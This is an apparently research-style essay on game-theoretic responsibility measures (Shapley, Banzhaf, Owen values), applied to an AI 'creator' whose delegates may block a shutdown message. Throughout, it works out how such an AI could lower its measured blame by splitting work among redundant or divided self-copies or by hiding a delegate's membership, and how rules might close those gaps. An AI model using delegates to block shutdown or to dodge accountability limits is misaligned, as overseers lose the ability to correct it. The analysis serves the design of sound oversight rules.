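Some accounts of responsibility compare whole strategies from the start. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, represent a situation as a game tree, in which players and chance take turns and a player may not know exactly which point the game has reached. They define three ways in which a group of players, or a single player, can be responsible for an outcome:

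- *Forward* responsibility looks at the game before anyone has moved. A group has it if some joint strategy would guarantee that the outcome never happens, whatever the other players and chance do.
- *Strategic backward* responsibility looks at a particular course of events that ended in the outcome. A group has it if, at some point along the way, it had a strategy that would have guaranteed avoiding the outcome from then on, given what its members knew.
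- *Causal backward* responsibility takes the other players' strategies and the actual results of chance as given. A group has it if a different strategy of its own would then have avoided the outcome, even if nobody in the group could have known this.

In each case the group must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the condition. Baier and colleagues prove that a group is forward responsible exactly when it contains a strategically responsible group for every course of events that ends in the outcome, and no smaller part of it does.

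The assassin is responsible in all three senses, because never poisoning the water is a strategy that covers both visits. The odd pair of actions disappears because one player makes both decisions, and it would return if each visit had its own player. Baier and colleagues prove that causal backward responsibility coincides with but-for causation, but this doesn't bring the pair back here, because their proof treats each variable in the causal model as a separate player.

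A creator whose delegates are the only threat to the message is also responsible in all three senses, because the message is sure to arrive if the creator launches none. This holds even if the creator can't stop its delegates after launch, since strategic backward responsibility requires only one point at which the creator could have prevented the outcome, and the creator had one before the first launch.

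The definitions also distinguish building an agent from inciting one. In one of Baier and colleagues' examples, guard 1 loads a gun, guard 2 declines to fire it, and guard 3 kills the prisoner with another gun that was already loaded. If guard 3 fired only to finish what guard 1 had begun, both are causally responsible, and a calculation based on the Shapley value gives each a share of 1/2. But only guard 3 is strategically responsible, because guard 1 could not have been sure that guard 3 would hold fire if the first gun stayed empty. A creator has more control than guard 1, because a delegate that it never builds cannot act.

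Requiring a guarantee is the weakness of the forward and strategic definitions. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that a cable fault will stop the message whatever anyone does, no strategy guarantees its arrival, and nobody is responsible in either sense. Causal backward responsibility still applies, because it takes the actual results of chance as given. If the cable held, the creator's launches made the difference. The plan's blameworthiness hardly changes from 0.969, which is a good reason to prefer a measure based on probabilities when the creator's control is almost complete.

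### Plans that several agents carry out

A plan may also assign tasks to several agents. Alechina and colleagues translate such team plans into causal models. For each task, the model has one variable for whether earlier steps have made the task possible, one for whether the assigned agent intends to do it, and one for whether the agent does it. The agent does the task if the first two are true. Responsibility for the plan's failure depends on the intention variables.

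Alechina and colleagues give the example of a road upgrade. One contractor must do preparatory work, a second must then lay cables, and the first must finally surface the road. Neither does anything, and the upgrade fails. If the second contractor was willing to lay the cables, the first contractor's two omissions caused the failure, and the second contractor's responsibility is 0. If the second contractor was also unwilling, three omissions caused the failure, and the second contractor's responsibility is 1/3. Nobody can tell which is true, since the second contractor never had the chance to start. Alechina and colleagues suggest presuming that agents intended to do their tasks unless there is evidence otherwise, which makes the second contractor's blame 0.

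This method helps identify who let the team down, but it is poorly suited to judging a creator. Its scores depend on who was assigned each task, and it assumes that the agents agreed to the assignment. Whoever drew up the plan doesn't appear in the model unless they also have a task. If the first contractor had handed the preparatory work to a subcontractor, and all three had been unwilling, the first contractor's share would have fallen from 2/3 to 1/3. A creator that gave every task to its delegates would have no share. To hold the creator responsible, the judge would have to add its launches of delegates to the model as the creator's tasks.

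An agent can also use judgments about responsibility to choose a plan before anyone acts. In *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, an agent *anticipates* responsibility under a plan if some possible starting situation and some combination of the others' plans would make it responsible. Suppose two vehicles approach a junction and will collide if both move at once. A vehicle that moves anticipates passive responsibility for a collision, because the other might move too and waiting would have prevented the crash. If both wait, they don't collide. The paper proves more generally that if every agent chooses a plan under which it anticipates no passive responsibility for missing a shared goal, the group achieves the goal whenever it is achievable, even if the agents can't communicate.

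As a rule for creators, this is too weak if it bans anticipated active responsibility and too strict if it bans anticipated passive responsibility. Active responsibility requires a guarantee, and the model treats every plan of the other agents as possible. If the delegates count as agents, they might all do nothing, so a creator never anticipates active responsibility for what they do, however reliable they are. A ban on anticipated passive responsibility would forbid the creator to launch even a bookkeeping delegate, because an outsider might use the accounts to stop the message. The paper acknowledges that it would be more intuitive to ask whether an outcome was reasonably likely, but its model has no probabilities. Plan-level blameworthiness uses probabilities, so a remote possibility of misuse adds very little to the creator's blameworthiness.

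### What to compare the plan with

A plan's blameworthiness depends on which other plans the judge compares it with. To measure blame, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare an action with every alternative and take the highest result. For praise, they compare the action with a default, usually doing nothing, because otherwise Bob would get full credit for Tom's survival if he could have shot Tom but left him alone. A judge of delegation might also compare the plan with doing the same task without delegates.

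These baselines give very different results in the following three cases:

- **Blocking.** The creator launches the five delegates from the earlier example in order to block the message. It could have blocked the message by itself with certainty.
- **Copying.** The creator's owner asks it to copy some records. It uses delegates, which crowd the network and give the message a 0.30 chance of failing. Copying the records alone would have reduced this to 0.05, at an extra cost of 10% of *N*. Leaving the records uncopied would have reduced it to 0, at a cost of 60% of *N*.
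- **Cable.** The creator's delegates do unrelated work while a damaged cable gives the message a 0.90 chance of failing. The creator could have repaired the cable at a cost of 20% of *N*.

| Case | Doing nothing | Same task without delegates | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | 0.969 | 0 | 0.969 |
| Copying | 0.120 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Cable | 0 | 0 | 0.720 |

Comparing the plan with the same task done alone measures only how much delegation added to the danger, so it clears the creator completely in the blocking case, where the task itself was the harm. Comparing the plan with the best alternative works well for both blocking and copying. In the copying case, the best alternative is the safer way of doing the job, provided that the judge counts uncopied records as a loss. But in the cable case, this comparison assigns the creator 0.720 in blame for a fault that neither it nor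 its delegates had anything to do with.

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) formalises two principles that differ in much the same way. The Asimovian principle, based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, forbids a plan that ends in some harm if any other plan would have avoided that harm. The do-no-harm principle forbids the plan only if the agent could have avoided the harm by skipping some of the plan's own actions. Only the Asimovian principle would require the creator to repair the cable. That principle can also leave an agent with no permissible plan. In the trolley problem, where an agent can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, each plan ends in a death that the other would have avoided.

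The do-no-harm principle considers every subset of the plan's actions, which matters when delegates are redundant. Lindner and colleagues give a similar example in discussing when an effect is a means to a goal. If an electric light and a candle both illuminate a room, an object in it stays visible unless both are out. But always removing everything at once would be a mistake, because if someone presses a toggle switch twice, removing both presses leaves the light as it was, while removing one changes it. If a creator launches five redundant delegates that never fail, skipping all five launches saves the message. If the delegates are divided, skipping any one launch saves it. The plan is impermissible either way, regardless of the number of delegates.

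Considering subsets also works better than comparing the plan only with doing nothing. Suppose the creator repairs the damaged cable and then launches delegates that block the message with probability 0.90. Compared with doing nothing, the plan made the outcome no more likely. If the judge removes the launches but keeps the repair, the message arrives, and the plan's blameworthiness is 0.90. Lindner and colleagues designed their principle for plans like this, in which one action removes a harm and a later one brings it back.

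Their principle gives only a yes or a no, and their plans have no uncertain effects. But a judge could use the same idea to limit the alternatives in the blameworthiness formula to plans that leave out some of the creator's actions, plus the plan of doing the same task without delegates. This gives 0.969 for blocking, 0.225 for copying and 0 for the cable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner already use a restricted *reference set* of alternatives in their definition of intention, though not in their definition of blame. They suggest that it might contain the default action and whatever society regards as the moral choice. If the creator had a duty to keep the line open, the judge could add repairing the cable to the set, and the figure for the cable would return to 0.720.

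As with the group measure, the comparison has to begin before the creator builds anything. Suppose that on Monday the creator builds a dispatcher, which will launch the five delegates on Tuesday unless it receives an order to cancel. Comparing the creator's conduct with doing nothing gives 0 if the judge looks only at Tuesday, but 0.969 if the comparison starts from Monday.

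## Dividing blame among creator and delegates, and what splitting does to the shares

A judge who evaluates the whole plan assigns the creator one figure for blame and treats its delegates as tools. But if the delegates are agents that could have refused, the judge may want to blame them too. The group measure then gives a single figure for the creator and delegates together. Friedenberg and Halpern divide this figure using the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to share the gains from cooperation.

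Imagine that the agents join the group one at a time, in random order. Each arrival raises the group's blameworthiness by some amount, which may be 0. An agent's share is the average of what it adds, taken over all possible orders. If there are *M* agents in all and |*G*| is the number of agents in a group *G*, the share of agent *j* is

Σ [(|*G*| − 1)! × (*M* − |*G*|)! / *M*!] × [*gb*(*G*) − *gb*(*G* without *j*)]

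where the sum covers every group *G* that includes *j*. The first bracket is the probability that, just after *j* joins, the agents present are exactly those in *G*.

### Three axioms

Friedenberg and Halpern arrive at this formula from three requirements:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the blameworthiness of the full group. This need not hold for smaller groups. Five fishermen who could have changed nothing by themselves have a group blameworthiness of 0, yet each may carry a share of what all 100 could have prevented.
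- *Symmetry*: renaming the agents does not change anyone's share.
- *Strong monotonicity*: if an agent adds at least as much to the blameworthiness of every group in one scenario as it does in another, its share is at least as large in the first.

The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all three. In the committee example, member 1 put the group's blameworthiness at 0.390 and her own at 0.073. By efficiency, the other six members share the remaining 0.317. She held the same beliefs about all of them, so by symmetry each gets about 0.053, whichever way they voted.

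Efficiency is the axiom that matters most for a creator. It fixes the total blame, so any blame the creator sheds must go to another agent. Not everyone accepts this axiom. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss the philosopher David Cooper, who argued in 1968 that collective responsibility can't always be divided, just as no single ingredient accounts for a fixed part of a stew's flavour.

### Two vehicles in the snow

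Mu and Najib apply the Shapley value to games that unfold over time and involve chance. For each group of agents, they calculate the lowest probability of the outcome if those agents keep to their actual strategies while everyone else tries to prevent it.

In their snowy junction example, neither vehicle brakes, and the probability of a crash is 1. It would have been 0.12 if both had braked, 0.2 if only vehicle 1 had, and 0.6 if only vehicle 2 had, because vehicle 2 often fails to stop. Vehicle 1's failure to brake therefore adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 if it is counted first and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it is counted second, for an average of 0.64. Vehicle 2's failure adds 0.08 or 0.4, for an average of 0.24. These shares add up to 0.88, the amount by which the two vehicles could have reduced the probability of a crash by braking.

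Vehicle 1 gets more of the blame because its brakes were more likely to work. We get the same shares if we start, as Friedenberg and Halpern do, from what each group could have prevented: 0.8 for vehicle 1, 0.4 for vehicle 2 and 0.88 for both. The two methods always agree when coordination costs nothing, because reversing the order of arrival turns one calculation into the other.

Mu and Najib also study agents that weigh their expected rewards against their shares of responsibility when choosing a strategy. Such an agent has a reason to seek arrangements that shrink its share. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) also uses the Shapley value, in this case to divide a team's overall score among language-model agents. It replays the record of their work with some agents removed. The remaining agents write new messages, while the removed ones produce only a baseline output, such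 as doing nothing.

### The creator's share

Suppose a creator launches *n* delegates that never fail, and nothing else threatens the shutdown message. The creator could have launched none without losing anything, and each delegate could have refused to act.

If the delegates are redundant, the creator could have saved the message by launching nothing, or all *n* delegates could have saved it by refusing. If these *n* + 1 agents join in a random order, the creator adds 1 unless it joins last, which happens with probability 1/(*n*+1). Its share is therefore *n*/(*n*+1), and the delegates divide the remaining 1/(*n*+1) equally.

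If the delegates are divided, any one agent could have saved the message. Whoever joins first adds 1 and the others add nothing, so each agent's share is 1/(*n*+1). A creator with five delegates therefore has a share of 5/6 if they are redundant, but only 1/6 if they are divided.

The same reasoning covers arrangements in between. If any *t* of the *n* delegates are enough to block the message, it takes *n* − *t* + 1 refusals to save it. The creator adds 1 whenever fewer delegates than that have joined before it, so its share is (*n* − *t* + 1)/(*n* + 1). Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, each of *n* separate launches has responsibility 1/(*n* − *t* + 1). For five delegates, the figures are:

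| Delegates needed to block the message | Chockler and Halpern's responsibility, per launch | Creator's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (redundant) | 0.200 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 5 (divided) | 1.000 | 0.167 |

The two columns always multiply to 1/(*n*+1), so for a given number of delegates, lowering one raises the other. An AI trying to stay under a limit on Chockler and Halpern's measure would build redundant delegates, but it would build divided ones if the limit applied to its Shapley share.

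Dividing the plan among delegates has a drawback for the creator, because one failure ruins it. Redundant delegates that may fail still take some of the blame. If five such delegates each have an independent 0.5 chance of blocking the message, the plan's blameworthiness is 0.969. The creator's Shapley share is 0.672, and each delegate's is about 0.059.

These figures assume that the delegates had a choice. A delegate that could not have refused, such as a simple timer, adds nothing to any group and has a share of 0, so a creator that uses only timers has a share of 1. A creator can pass on blame only to delegates that could have refused, but they don't have to be likely to refuse, because the group measure also counts options that the agents would never have wanted to take. Five divided delegates therefore take five-sixths of the blame even if they never use their ability to refuse. Redundant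 delegates take blame only if they could have refused together, so if they cannot coordinate, the creator keeps the whole share.

The result also depends on whether the judge treats the creator as one agent. If each launch counts as a separate agent, every delegate is paired with its own launch, and stopping either one removes that delegate's contribution. By symmetry, the *n* launches and *n* delegates all get equal shares, so the launches' shares total 1/2 for any *n*, in both the redundant and the divided case.

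When nobody else is involved, the creator and its delegates together have all the blame, however it is divided among them. A judge could therefore assign the creator its delegates' shares as well as its own, but this method fails when an outsider is also involved.

### An outsider that would have been enough

Suppose an outsider also blocks the message and would have succeeded without the creator. Suppose too that the two could easily have agreed to hold back. Otherwise, the group measure would assign hardly any blame to anyone.

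If the creator acts without delegates, the message can arrive only if the creator and the outsider both refrain from blocking it. Whichever of the two joins second adds 1, so each has a share of 1/2.

If the creator uses *n* divided delegates, saving the message still requires the outsider to hold back, but on the creator's side any one of *n* + 1 agents holding back is enough. The outsider adds 1 unless it joins first, so its share is (*n*+1)/(*n*+2). The creator and all its delegates together have only 1/(*n*+2). With five delegates, their total is 1/7 and the outsider's share is 6/7.

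Adding up the shares therefore doesn't undo the split. The split is also unfair to the outsider, whose blame rises from 0.5 to 0.857 although it did nothing different. This happens because the Shapley value gives more blame to an agent that nobody else can replace, and the creator's side could now have been stopped at six points, while only the outsider could have stopped itself.

Redundant delegates help the creator much less here. With one delegate, the redundant and divided cases are identical, and the total for the creator's side falls to 1/3. Adding redundant delegates raises the total again, to 5/12 with two and 10/21 with five, and it approaches 1/2 without reaching it.

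The outsider also provides a counterexample to Mu and Najib's claim that an agent's share cannot fall when a judge widens the definition of the outcome, provided the wider outcome was avoidable. If the outcome is that the creator blocks the message, a creator without delegates has a share of 1. If the outcome is that anyone blocks it, which the two agents could also have avoided, the creator's share is 1/2. The proof wrongly assumes that every agent's Shapley value must rise if every group's value rises. A rule that uses these shares must therefore specify the outcome carefully, because "the message did not arrive" and "the creator kept the message out" lead to different shares of blame for the same conduct.

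Splitting has the opposite effect if the outsider's contribution was necessary rather than sufficient. Any one agent could then have saved the message, so all have equal shares. The creator and *n* divided delegates together have (*n*+1)/(*n*+2), which is 6/7 with five delegates, so splitting reduces the outsider's share. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) describes the same effect in markets for data, using games with diminishing returns, where a player adds less to a group the more members it already has. A player that enters several copies of itself there can get a larger Shapley total, even though the extra copies add nothing of value. The game with a sufficient outsider doesn't have diminishing returns, because the creator adds nothing on its own and everything once the outsider has joined.

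### The Banzhaf index

The *Banzhaf index* is the best-known alternative to the Shapley value. It averages what an agent adds to each possible group of the other agents, giving every group equal weight. Aziz and Paterson (2009), in *False name manipulations in weighted voting games*, call this version probabilistic and distinguish it from a normalised version, which scales the agents' figures to add up to 1.

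The raw index is appealing to anyone worried about splitting because, when a player splits in two, the parts' figures add up to exactly what the player had before. Aziz and Paterson's proof shows why this holds in voting games. For every group in which the original player made the difference, there are two cases in which one of its parts does. But there are also twice as many groups to average over, so the total stays the same.

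The protection doesn't extend to a second split. With one divided delegate and a sufficient outsider, the creator and the delegate each have a raw index of 1/4, for a total of 1/2. If that delegate's work is split between two new delegates, they have 1/8 each, which adds up to the old delegate's 1/4. But the creator's index drops from 1/4 to 1/8, because one more agent could now have done the preventing in its place, so the total falls to 3/8. With *n* divided delegates, each agent on the creator's side makes a difference only to the group consisting of the outsider alone, which is one of 2ⁿ⁺¹ groups. The total for the creator's side is therefore (*n*+1)/2ⁿ⁺¹.

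| Divided delegates | Creator's side, Shapley | Outsider, Shapley | Creator's side, raw Banzhaf | Outsider, raw Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.143 | 0.857 | 0.094 | 0.984 |
| 9 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.010 | 0.999 |

Once there are more than a few delegates, the creator can shed blame much faster under the Banzhaf index than under the Shapley value. The first delegate leaves the Banzhaf total for the creator's side at 0.5 but raises the outsider's figure to 0.75. If the figures are normalised, the first delegate reduces the total for the creator's side from 0.5 to 0.4.

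*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) derives an equivalent formula for people who sell training data under several names. In its example, two sellers' data are worthless unless combined, and one seller splits its data among *k* names, all of which are needed. That seller's raw Banzhaf total is *k*/2ᵏ, the same as for a creator with *k* − 1 delegates. A falling total is useful in a data market because it discourages splitting, but it rewards splitting when the index measures blame.

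### Rewarding better conduct

A rule for dividing blame should also give agents a reason to behave better. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2021) call a rule *performance-monotonic* if an agent never gets more blame for switching to a policy that gives equal or better results while the other agents' policies stay fixed. Neither the Shapley value nor the Banzhaf index is performance-monotonic.

A creator could be punished for caution. Suppose its delegates create network traffic that may crowd out the shutdown message, and an outsider operates the line. If the creator relies on the operator to manage the traffic, the message fails with probability 0.5 when the operator is careless and 0 when the operator is careful. If the creator instead gives its delegates a fixed traffic limit that the operator can't adjust, the message fails with probability 0.4 either way. The operator is in fact careless,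 so the fixed limit is safer. But the creator's Shapley share is 0.05 if it relies on the operator and 0.2 if it sets the limit. The share is higher with the limit because it also averages in the case where the operator is careful, and there the limit raises the probability of failure from 0 to 0.4.

Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation in which one agent steered across a grid and a second could override it but incurred a penalty for doing so. The second agent chose when to override based on an estimate of how reliably the first would act. Its blame should have been lowest when the estimate was correct, but under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index it was not.

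They prove that any method has this defect if it satisfies efficiency and symmetry and gives no blame to agents that never make a difference. A method must therefore give up either performance monotonicity or one of those three properties. Blaming each agent only for what it could have improved alone is performance-monotonic, but it brings back the fishermen's problem.

The Banzhaf index can also assign more total blame than the group bears. In the outsider example with one delegate, the raw figures add up to 1.25, while the group's blameworthiness is 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues observed this over-blaming in a second simulation, in which four agents moved through a graph and earned a reward when at least *m* of them chose the lower level. All four always chose the upper one. With *m* = 2, each agent made the difference in three of the eight possible groups of the others, so the four indices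 added up to 1.5 times the reward the team had lost. The Shapley shares added up to the correct total for every *m*.

As a compromise, Triantafyllou and colleagues propose *average participation*. For each group of agents, the method takes the improvement the group could have made and divides it equally among the members who make a difference to at least one group. It then averages the results over all groups. The method satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity and never over-blames.

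Average participation also gives a different result when a creator splits, a case Triantafyllou and colleagues do not consider. With a sufficient outsider and no delegates, the creator and the outsider each get 0.167. With five divided delegates, the creator's side gets 0.361 in total and the outsider gets 0.135, so splitting does not shift blame onto the outsider under this method. The creator's own share falls to 0.060, however, so a judge would still have to add the delegates' shares to it. The method also assigns less than half of the total blame in this example, which makes it a poor basis for a full charge.

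### False names in voting games

Game theorists have long studied splitting as a way to get more, usually more votes or money. In a *weighted voting game*, each player has a number of votes, and a group wins if its votes reach a quota. A player that enters under several names divides its votes among them. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of three players with two votes each and a quota of six. All three are needed to win, so each has a Shapley share of 1/3. If one player splits into two players with one vote each, all four are needed, so each has 1/4 and the two parts together have 1/2.

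Preventing an outcome often has the same structure, where a group "wins" if it could have saved the message. Aziz and colleagues show that in a game with *n* players, splitting in two multiplies a player's Shapley total by at most 2*n*/(*n*+1), which is less than 2. Splitting can reduce the total, but to no less than 2/(*n*+1) of its old value. For the normalised Banzhaf index, the total can at most double and can't fall below 1/*n* of its old value.

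Unlike a player who wants money and so cares about the upper limits, a creator that wants less blame cares about the lower ones, which do little to prevent this when many agents are involved. Suppose a creator and nine outsiders each block the message, and any one of them would have been enough. Each has a share of 1/10. If the creator divides its work with one delegate so that both are needed, their joint total drops to 1/55, the lowest the limit allows. But the limit covers only a split in two. If the creator divides its work with nine delegates so that all ten are needed, their total drops to about 1 in 92,000.

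The example with one outsider also appears in the paper by Aziz and colleagues, as a warning to manipulators. Two players have *N* votes each, and the quota is *N* + 1. If one of them splits into *N* players with a single vote each, its total falls from 1/2 to 1/(*N*+1), which matches the total for a creator with *N* − 1 divided delegates. (For a split in two with *N* = 5, the paper gives the new total as 2/3. The correct figure is 1/3, because the two parts have only five votes between them and can't reach the quota of six without the other player.)

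Aziz and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a player can raise its share by splitting is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. This does little to stop a creator from reducing its blame, because the theorem concerns splits that raise a share, and a creator that designs its own delegates can choose an arrangement that it knows will lower its share. In the paper's experiments, which tried every way of dividing a player's votes in two, at least one split raised the player's Shapley share in over 95% of random voting games. Most splits, however, lowered the share, which would hurt a player seeking money but help a creator seeking less blame.

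Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2021), in *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*, study splits into any number of names. If one player has many votes and all the others have one each, splitting into single votes gives the large player at least half the Shapley total of its best split. No such guarantee exists for the Banzhaf index. The result requires all the other players to be small, so it doesn't cover cases where one outsider could have blocked the message alone.

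Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can both give every reported name its exact Shapley share and ensure that nobody raises their total payment by using more names. The outsider example shows that, for blame, no rule can both give every agent its exact Shapley share and ensure that a creator never lowers its side's total by splitting.

They point out that if each extra name takes resources to create, splitting is worthwhile only up to a point, and the same is true of delegates. With one sufficient outsider, the first divided delegate lowers the total for the creator's side by 1/6, the second by 1/12 and the fifth by only 1/42. But an AI that can copy itself using almost no resources has little reason to stop at five. Making delegates harder to create would also penalise creators that use them for harmless work. Counting the creator and all its delegates as one agent would keep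 their total at 1/2, however many delegates it had.

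## Rules that count the creator and its delegates as one

Game theory already has a rule that treats a group of players as one player when dividing a total, and then divides the group's share among its members. Guillermo Owen published it in 1977 for negotiations in which some players prefer to act together. Such a group is called a *union*, and a player without partners forms a union alone.

The *Owen value* works like the Shapley value, with one restriction on the order of arrival. The unions arrive in random order, and all the members of a union arrive, also in random order, before the next union begins. An agent's share is still the average of what it adds. In the notation of He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, adapted to blame, the share of agent *j* is

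Σ [|*R*|! × (*m* − |*R*| − 1)! / *m*!] × [|*S*|! × (*b* − |*S*| − 1)! / *b*!] × [*gb*(*R*, *S* and *j*) − *gb*(*R* and *S*)]

Here *m* is the number of unions and *b* is the number of agents in *j*'s union. The sum covers every set *R* of other unions that could have arrived before *j*'s, and every set *S* of fellow members that could have arrived before *j*.

A union's members arrive consecutively, so the amounts they add sum to what the union would have added by arriving all at once. The union's total is therefore its Shapley value in the *quotient game*, a smaller game whose players are the unions. The number of agents in a union affects this game only if it changes what the union could have prevented.

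### The outsider example again

If the creator and its *n* delegates form one union, and the outsider, who would have blocked the message anyway, forms another, the quotient game is the same as when the creator acts without delegates. Each union's total share of the blame is therefore 1/2 for every *n*, whether the delegates are redundant or divided. When the creator splits its work among five divided delegates, the outsider now takes 1/2 of the blame instead of 6/7.

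The rule also preserves the share of an outsider whose contribution was necessary. Either union could have saved the message by itself in that case, so each again has a share of 1/2. Under the plain Shapley value, the outsider's share would have fallen to 1/7.

The table shows the case of a sufficient outsider and divided delegates. Its last column uses the Banzhaf–Owen value, which applies the Banzhaf index both between unions and inside them.

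| Divided delegates | Creator's side, plain Shapley | Creator's side, Owen | Creator alone, Owen | Creator's side, Banzhaf–Owen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.143 | 0.500 | 0.083 | 0.094 |
| 9 | 0.091 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.010 |

The creator's own share of the blame still shrinks when it creates delegates, because it divides a fixed total with them. A judge who wants to remove the incentive to split must assign the whole total to the creator.

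Declaring the creator and its delegates a union does not help under the Banzhaf–Owen value, which gives them the same shrinking totals as the raw Banzhaf index. The Owen value is useful here because a union's total equals its value in the quotient game. *Necessary players and values* (2024) points out that the Banzhaf–Owen value lacks this property. The symmetric coalitional Banzhaf value, a variant from 2002, does have it.

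Extra delegates still raise the total for the creator's union when they make the outcome more likely. Suppose the outsider blocks the message with probability 0.5, and each of the creator's redundant delegates independently blocks it with the same probability. The union's total is 0.375 with one delegate and 0.727 with five.

Owen derived the value from five axioms. Efficiency, additivity and a zero share for agents that never make a difference also hold for the Shapley value. The other two replace ordinary symmetry by requiring equal shares for equal contributors within a union and equal totals for unions that contribute equally. An outsider whose contribution was necessary gets 1/2 whether the creator works alone or builds five divided delegates. One could object that this is unfair to the outsider in the second case, because each delegate gets only 1/12 though its act was exactly as decisive.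 But the outsider had no say in how many delegates the creator built.

The rule must also give unions equal weight regardless of size. *Weighted Shapley levels values* (Besner, 2017) discusses values that weight unions by their number of members. Under such a weighting, if the outsider's contribution was necessary, five divided delegates would reduce the total for the creator's side from 1/2 to 1/7, reopening the loophole.

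The total for the creator's union also depends on how a judge groups the outsiders. *Share functions for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation* (Álvarez-Mozos, van den Brink and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a majority vote between two unions of unequal size, in which the larger union gets everything. Suppose five agents act, including the creator and its delegate, and any three are enough to block the message. If the three outsiders are separate, the creator's union has a total of 1/2. If the outsiders form a union, the creator's union has a total of 0, because the outsiders could have saved the message by themselves and the creator's union could not.

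A creator would also gain by passing off a delegate as an outsider. With five divided delegates and a sufficient outsider, leaving one delegate out of the union reduces the union's total blame from 1/2 to 1/6. The protection therefore depends on how accurately the judge identifies who belongs to the union.

A further assumption is that what one union could have prevented does not depend on how the other agents are grouped. *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities* (Casajus, Funaki and Huettner, 2025) studies a generalisation of the Shapley value for games in which a group's worth does depend on how everyone else is grouped. This value averages the group's worth over the possible groupings of the others. Blame could depend on grouping in this way if an outsider could have talked one creator out of its plan but could not have persuaded fifty delegates separately.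 A judge who knows which unions existed does not need to average, and can use what the outsider could have done about the actual union.

### Delegates that create delegates

A single union keeps the outsider's share of the blame fixed when a delegate adds helpers, but the shares of the agents inside the union can still change. Suppose a creator launches two delegates, both needed, and an outsider is sufficient on its own. The creator and the delegates each have 1/6 of the blame. If the first delegate then launches four helpers, all needed, each of the seven agents in the union has 1/14. The creator and the second delegate lose more than half of their blame without doing anything different, while the combined share of the first delegate and its helpers rises from 1/6 to 5/14.

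Unions inside unions prevent this. *On egalitarian values for cooperative games with level structures* (Alonso-Meijide, Costa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of five flat owners who share a monthly parking fee of €216. If they split it equally, each pays €43.20. The owners use two lifts, each lift serves two floors, and two of the owners share a floor. If they divide the fee equally between lifts, then floors, then owners, the two who share a floor pay €27 each and everyone else pays €54. If ten owners shared that floor instead, the owners on the other floors would still pay the same share of a given fee.

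*A Value for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation* (Winter, 1989) extends Owen's value to such structures by having the members of every union, at every level, arrive together. If the first delegate and its four helpers form a union within the creator's union, that inner union gets 1/6 in total, however many helpers it contains, and the creator and the second delegate keep 1/6 each.

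*From Hierarchies to Levels* (Álvarez-Mozos, van den Brink and colleagues, 2015) shows how to derive the nested unions from a tree of superiors and subordinates. An agent's *team* consists of the agent and everyone below it. One of the paper's rules first separates the top agent from all its subordinates, then divides the subordinates into teams, and repeats both steps within each team. In the example, the creator has 1/4 and its subordinates share another 1/4. The two delegates' teams have 1/8 each, so the first delegate has 1/16 and each helper has 1/64.

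Under this rule, even the creator's own share is 1/4 whether it creates one delegate or many, redundant or divided, as long as they could together have refused. But creating the first delegate still halves that share from 1/2, so there is still a reason to charge the creator for the whole union.

### Rules without declared unions

A judge may not know which agents belong together, so a rule that resisted splitting without this information would be better. Knudsen and Østerdal (2005) look for such rules in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*. They call a rule *merging-proof* if a set of players never gets more in total by merging into one, and *splitting-proof* if a player never gets more by splitting. These names are misleading for blame because they were chosen for sharing benefits. When a rule divides blame, merging-proofness stops a creator from reducing its total blame by splitting.

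Their first theorem is that no anonymous rule (one that ignores players' names) has both properties. A blame example proves this. If three agents each block the message and any one would have been enough, an anonymous rule must give each 1/3 of the blame, or 1/2 each if there are only two such agents. Now suppose two of the three are parts of one creator. The creator's total would have to be 2/3 when its parts are counted separately and 1/2 when they are counted as one, but a rule with both properties would give the same total either way. The Owen value avoids the contradiction because it takes the list of unions as an extra input, so it treats three separate agents and a creator in two parts as different cases.

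Merging-proofness alone is possible but has a drawback. Dividing the total equally among all the agents is merging-proof, and a creator could never lower its side's total by splitting. But it could lower that total by adding bystanders to the count, since equal division blames even agents that made no difference.

A more demanding rule would require every group to bear at least as much blame as it could have prevented by itself. Game theorists call the divisions that meet this requirement the *core*. Knudsen and Østerdal prove that no anonymous rule that always selects from the core is merging-proof on all games where the core is non-empty. Their counterexample has the same structure as the outsider example with one delegate. The outsider could have saved the message together with either the creator or the delegate, so the only division in the core gives the outsider all the blame. A creator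 that would have borne 1/2 of the blame alone can therefore reduce its side's total to 0 by adding one delegate.

The conflict disappears in convex games, where an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it. Knudsen and Østerdal show that in these games the *Dutta–Ray solution*, which selects the most equal division in the core, is merging-proof. The outsider example is not convex once the creator has a delegate, because the creator adds 1 if only the outsider has joined but nothing if the delegate has joined too.

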